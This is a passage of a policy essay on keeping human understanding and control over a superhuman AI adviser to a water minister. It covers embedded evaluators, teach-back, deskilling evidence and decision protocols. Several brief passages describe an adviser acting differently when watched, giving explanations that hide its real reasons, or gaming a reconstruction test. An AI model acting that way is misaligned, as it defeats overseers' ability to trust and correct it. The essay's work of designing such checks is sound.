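The minister could also rely on people who know more about the adviser than she does. In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would have access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

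Given enough access, such assessors can see what a company hides from its customers, including how it trained its model and which test results it left out of an announcement. They could tell the minister whether the developer had changed her adviser since its last tests, or whether the adviser had performed badly on questions like hers. She would again be relying on human experts, so she could ask about their credentials, their interests and what their critics say.

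Bank examiners are a warning as well as a model. David Beim's 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the New York Fed's supervisors had become too deferential to the institutions they examined. AI assessors could also become too deferential, particularly if a company can end their access when it dislikes their findings. Legislators could reduce that risk by requiring companies to grant access, giving someone other than the company the power to approve redactions, and rotating the assessors. Having four groups, as OpenAI does, also helps, as long as they don't all use the same tests.

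The adviser outthinks the assessors too, so Rost's worry that checks fail together when overseers can't judge a system's work applies to them as much as to a legislature. They can test the adviser on questions with known answers, look for signs that it behaves differently when it thinks people are watching, and report whether the company fixed the problems they found. If they can't follow its case for resettlement either, they can tell the minister how far to trust the system in general, but not whether it is right about the valley.

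## Oversight that preserves understanding

Assessors can tell the water minister how far to trust her adviser, but she still has to explain to the valley's families why they must leave. She can do that only if she understands something about the decision, even though nobody can follow all of the adviser's reasoning.

### What people need to understand

She might try to understand how the adviser got from river records and ground surveys to a recommendation. She might understand only the main reasons, for example, that a higher dam could still fail in the worst floods. Or she might understand just what the options are and who would gain or lose from each.

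A patient who consents to her own operation may need to understand only the stakes. An official who decides for other people owes it to them to understand the main reasons as well, and her engineers should understand as much of the mechanism as people can. Voters need to know the stakes and enough of the reasons to dispute them. If every voter had to understand the case for a law, few existing laws would meet that standard, but a small panel of citizens could learn the reasons and report to everyone else.

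Understanding a decision here means being able to explain it in one's own words and say how it would change if the facts or aims changed. This is close to Hills's account of moral understanding. To test her understanding, the minister could be asked to explain the resettlement without notes and to say what would reverse it, such as a survey showing that a higher dam would hold. She could also be asked to apply her reasons to a different case, such as a valley of holiday homes that stand empty in the flood season.

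Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, distinguishes a checkpoint from a comprehension requirement. A checkpoint requires only a person's approval, so someone who understands nothing can satisfy it. Lumbroso proposes stating, for every important decision, the condition under which it would have gone the other way, in a form others can test. A one-word approval can still be genuine if the reasons are on record and the approver has read them.

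Lumbroso's example of a checkpoint comes from Virginia, where judges saw a ticked box recommending an alternative to prison for low-risk offenders. They could follow or ignore the recommendation without giving a reason, because both choices complied with the sentencing guidelines. A 2024 study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those they gave white defendants with the same risk score. Lumbroso accepts that written reasons might not have narrowed the gap, but without them nobody could examine why a judge had chosen a sentence.

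### How doctors check understanding

Doctors already use the own-words test, which they call teach-back. After explaining something, the doctor asks the patient to say it back in her own words, corrects any mistakes and asks again. AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare research, warns against asking "Do you understand?" because patients tend to say yes whether they do or not. Patients who repeat the doctor's exact words may not have understood either. The agency also suggests asking patients to demonstrate what they will do, since many who can state the right dose still measure it incorrectly.

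*Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies and found that the method worked in 19, but rated only four of the studies as high quality and seven as weak. In one study of 42 patients, 86% used an inhaler correctly after one round of teach-back, and all did after two. In another, teach-back helped diabetes patients remember more right afterwards, but they had no advantage two weeks later. The minister should therefore take the test again shortly before she signs.

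People who ask for consent often don't check that it is informed. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of research staff said they confirmed that participants had understood, but an earlier analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions found no confirmation in nearly 83% of them. Patients' own impressions are not a good substitute for checking. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a study in Romania, found that how well patients thought they understood differed from how well they actually did.

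Teach-back works partly because the doctor knows the right answer. At the ministry, only the adviser knows its full reasons, so only the adviser could check the minister's explanation, and it might approve an explanation that left out something important. The other tests depend less on the adviser's honesty. For example, the minister's staff can ask her to predict what the adviser would recommend if the case were changed, then ask the adviser and compare the two answers.

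### What reliance does to ability

A minister who passes these tests today might fail them in ten years if her ministry stops practising. The best-known evidence for this comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can become cancerous. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study of four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

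This may not be a loss of skill. The two groups of patients differed, nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking, and the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall significantly. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may simply have been busier. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the field evidence for loss of skill consists of this one contested study, a precedent from aviation, and some small or correlational findings.

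A newer trial found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. For inexperienced doctors the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%, but the difference almost disappeared after adjustment for differences between individual doctors. The trial could have missed a modest loss, because its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp. The Polish study estimated a fall of 31% in the odds of finding an adenoma.

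Experiments on reasoning give clearer results, but over much shorter periods. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested 1,222 people on fractions and reading comprehension. In the largest experiment, one group could use GPT-5 for 11 fraction problems and then lost it without warning. They solved 71% of the next three problems, compared with 77% for people who had never had it. Within the AI group, those who had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%. People chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have differed in other ways from those who asked for hints or clarifications. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) also found that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone.

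Fifteen minutes of work on fractions is weak evidence of what happens to engineers who rely on an adviser for ten years. But the difference between the effects of answers and hints is a reason for the ministry to have its engineers ask the adviser to help them work through a problem instead of just giving the answer, at least when there is time.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can also gain understanding from a system that outthinks them. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's internal workings for ideas missing from human games. They kept those that another AI program could learn and chose chess positions to illustrate each one.

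Four grandmasters suggested moves for a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and then tried new positions based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

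In one position, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke a pawn into advancing, then retreated, because the advanced pawn would be a weakness later. The grandmaster had developed the bishop in the natural way, and understood AlphaZero's move only when he studied the moves that followed. He had missed AlphaZero's plan in all four positions that illustrated this idea, but found it in two of four new ones. The attempt to teach another idea, valuing space over material, failed. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in one such position rejected it in a later one.

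The study had only four players and no comparison group, so the gains could partly reflect easier positions in the second test. Schut and colleagues had also discarded ideas that another program couldn't learn. The results therefore show that people can learn some superhuman ideas, but not how many. The grandmasters learned to recognise when a plan was strong without reproducing AlphaZero's calculations, which suggests that people can grasp a system's main reasons without understanding its mechanism.

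Chess is a favourable case because everyone agrees on what winning is, the board shows all the relevant facts, and a player can try an idea hundreds of times. Grandmasters are also already skilled enough to learn from examples, whereas the minister is a novice in hydraulics. Her engineers could learn more easily and then teach her. They might learn how the river behaves by changing the height of a simulated dam and watching what happens. They would learn much more slowly how displaced families fare, because each example takes decades and people disagree about what counts as a good result.

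### Judging before seeing the advice

One way the ministry can keep people thinking is to make them commit to an answer before they see the adviser's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that such measures reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three such measures failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

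In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose that a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. They calculated that this would be more accurate than showing people the AI's advice in all 10 existing datasets they used, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. The scheme needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and when the AI is wrong, it is about 12 percentage points less accurate than ordinary advice.

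This scheme would work badly for the minister, because her adviser is much better than anyone who could break a tie. In the earlier example, where the adviser is right 95% of the time and people 70%, the scheme would get about 889 of 1,000 questions right, compared with 950 for the adviser alone. She would do better to use her first judgment to decide what to ask. If she had expected to raise the dam, she could ask the adviser which of her assumptions was wrong. The main drawback is that her staff need time to study the question first.

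### Making people stop and give reasons

Deliberate friction makes people slow down before they accept AI advice. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave 129 students eight AI suggestions for improving a research proposal. Four were flawed on purpose, including one that cited invented studies. Students who had to write a reason for each decision accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, while the other students accepted 65%. Both groups accepted sound suggestions at about the same rate.

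Among students who didn't simply accept everything, the median time rose from about two minutes to five. Many of the reasons were shallow, such as "stronger evidence". *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that people often find the most effective kinds of friction frustrating, so busy officials will look for ways round them. It makes sense to save friction for decisions that are hard to undo. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) similarly recommends stricter controls on irreversible tasks. The ministry could let a sandbag delivery through at once but make officials pause before approving a demolition order.

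Friction gives people time to use what they know. The students could have spotted an invented study by looking it up, but five more minutes wouldn't help the minister find a mistake that no expert can see.

Written reasons are more useful if they also let other people test the decision. Lumbroso recommends recording the options, the recommendation, the reasons for it, how confident the decider is and why, and what would change the decision. His evidence comes from his own software projects, without a controlled comparison. When he audited ten entries meant to record what would change a decision, all ten gave the cost of changing it instead. If the families were told only that "moving everyone back would cost £40 million", they still wouldn't know what evidence could save their homes.

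Courts sometimes enforce a duty to give reasons. New Jersey's Supreme Court once reversed a judgment because the judge hadn't explained how he estimated the award. A minister advised by an AI should write her reasons before she decides, since afterwards she will be tempted to defend whatever she chose. She should also write them herself, because a record drafted by the adviser wouldn't show whether she understood the reasons.

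### Options in place of a recommendation

An adviser could also withhold its recommendation. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which presents competing answers with the evidence for and against each and leaves the conclusion to the person. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) recommends tools of this kind because they help people reason without reasoning for them. The minister would see what each option costs and whom it protects, and would have to weigh the options herself.

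Researchers are still working out how to build and test such tools. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compares different kinds of support, including a balanced analysis of each possible answer, and *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda. In five studies with 731 participants, cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task. This suggests that a list of trade-offs will help most if the minister's staff can easily check its entries.

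The drawback is that she loses the adviser's superior ability to weigh the evidence. She could recover some of it by reading the adviser's recommendation after she has ranked the options herself. The adviser would still choose which options and evidence to show her, so another system should check for omissions.

### Practice, panels and expiry dates

Regular practice without AI would keep the ministry's engineers able to do all this. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration, worried about errors in manual flying, encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. None of the colonoscopy or puzzle studies tested a practice schedule, so they don't show how much practice is enough. Practice on live decisions would also cause mistakes. If the engineers are right 70% of the time and the adviser 95%, letting them decide 50 questions alone would add 12 or 13 errors. They could avoid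 this by writing down their own answers while the ministry acts on the adviser's. The ministry would then pay only for their time, although a finance minister might object to paying for duplicate work.

A citizens' panel gives a few members of the public the time, which most voters don't have, to study an issue closely. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, 99 randomly chosen citizens chaired by a judge, spent several weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017. It heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides, and recommended replacing the constitutional ban. In 2018, 66% of voters agreed to remove it. A panel on the valley could question the adviser too, but a very persuasive AI could lead all its members to the same mistake, so they should also hear from a system instructed to debate the adviser. Panels are slow and expensive, and people outside the panel still have to decide whether to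 trust it.

Expiry dates force officials to decide again, because the adviser's authority ends if they do nothing. But officials can renew it without thinking. Congress made some of the surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act temporary, then renewed two of them repeatedly until they lapsed in 2020. Before each renewal, the ministry could require the minister to explain afresh why she still relies on the adviser and what would make her stop. Expiry dates are also little use for decisions that can't be undone, such as demolishing a village.

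### When a simple explanation is not the real one

All of these designs except the expiry date rely to some extent on what the adviser tells people, and an explanation simple enough to follow may not give the adviser's real reason. Lumbroso cites evidence that language models' stated reasoning can leave out what drove their answers, and that explanations can make people accept a recommendation whether or not it is correct. The minister might feel more confident without being any better informed. There may not even be a short list of main reasons to give her, because a recommendation could rest on ten thousand small considerations, and any five of them would misrepresent the case for it.

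One reply is to test the explanation by what it predicts. In Lumbroso's reconstruction test, someone who has seen only the record predicts whether the recommendation would change if a particular fact changed. Staff then put the original question and the altered one to the same model, without showing it the record. Suppose the adviser says it recommends resettlement because the chance of a great flood is 4%, and that it would leave the families alone if the chance were below 2.5%. Staff could alter the flood records to imply a chance of 1%. If the adviser still recommended resettlement, its recommendation would probably depend on something other than the stated reason. Staff could also change the valley's name, which should make no difference.

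Lumbroso hasn't yet run the test. A mismatch might come from an unstable model or missing context, and a match would show only that the explanation predicts the adviser's choices, not that its claims about the river are true. An adviser that recognised the test could also give answers chosen to match the record.

A better reply is that the minister's reasons don't have to be the adviser's. If the simple argument justifies resettlement by itself, and her engineers can check its premises, she can act on it however the adviser reached its conclusion. Mathematicians do much the same when they rely on a clear proof instead of the tangled one that came first. But if the simple argument makes resettlement look only slightly better than raising the dam, and the adviser calls the case overwhelming, any further confidence she has rests on trust in the adviser, and she should tell the families so.

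### Deciding about the dam

The most promising of these designs would fit together in the valley:

1. The minister's engineers rank the options and write down their reasons before they see any advice.
2. The adviser sets out the options, including moving the whole village uphill, with the evidence for and against each. Another system looks for anything it left out.
3. A panel of valley residents and other taxpayers questions both systems.
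4. The minister ranks the options, opens the sealed recommendation and asks about any disagreement.
5. She writes her decision in her own words, with the evidence that would reverse it, and defends it at a public meeting.
6. Her staff test the adviser's explanation by changing the facts.
7. The order lapses after a year unless she renews it before anyone demolishes a house.

At the end of this, she might be able to explain the stakes but not why resettlement is best. She could then choose steps she can defend and undo, such as keeping the reservoir low, installing flood warnings and paying rent elsewhere for families who want to leave, while her engineers keep learning.

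If the chance of a great flood is 4% over thirty years and about the same every year, a year's delay carries a risk of about 0.14%. With 200 lives at stake, that is an average of 0.27 deaths, before subtracting any that the warnings and the lower reservoir would prevent. Voters could reasonably accept that risk to get a decision their minister can explain. If the adviser put the chance of a flood next spring at 10%, a year's delay would mean an average of at least 20 deaths. The minister would then have good reason to move the families first, leave their houses standing, and work through the adviser's reasoning while the families could still go back.
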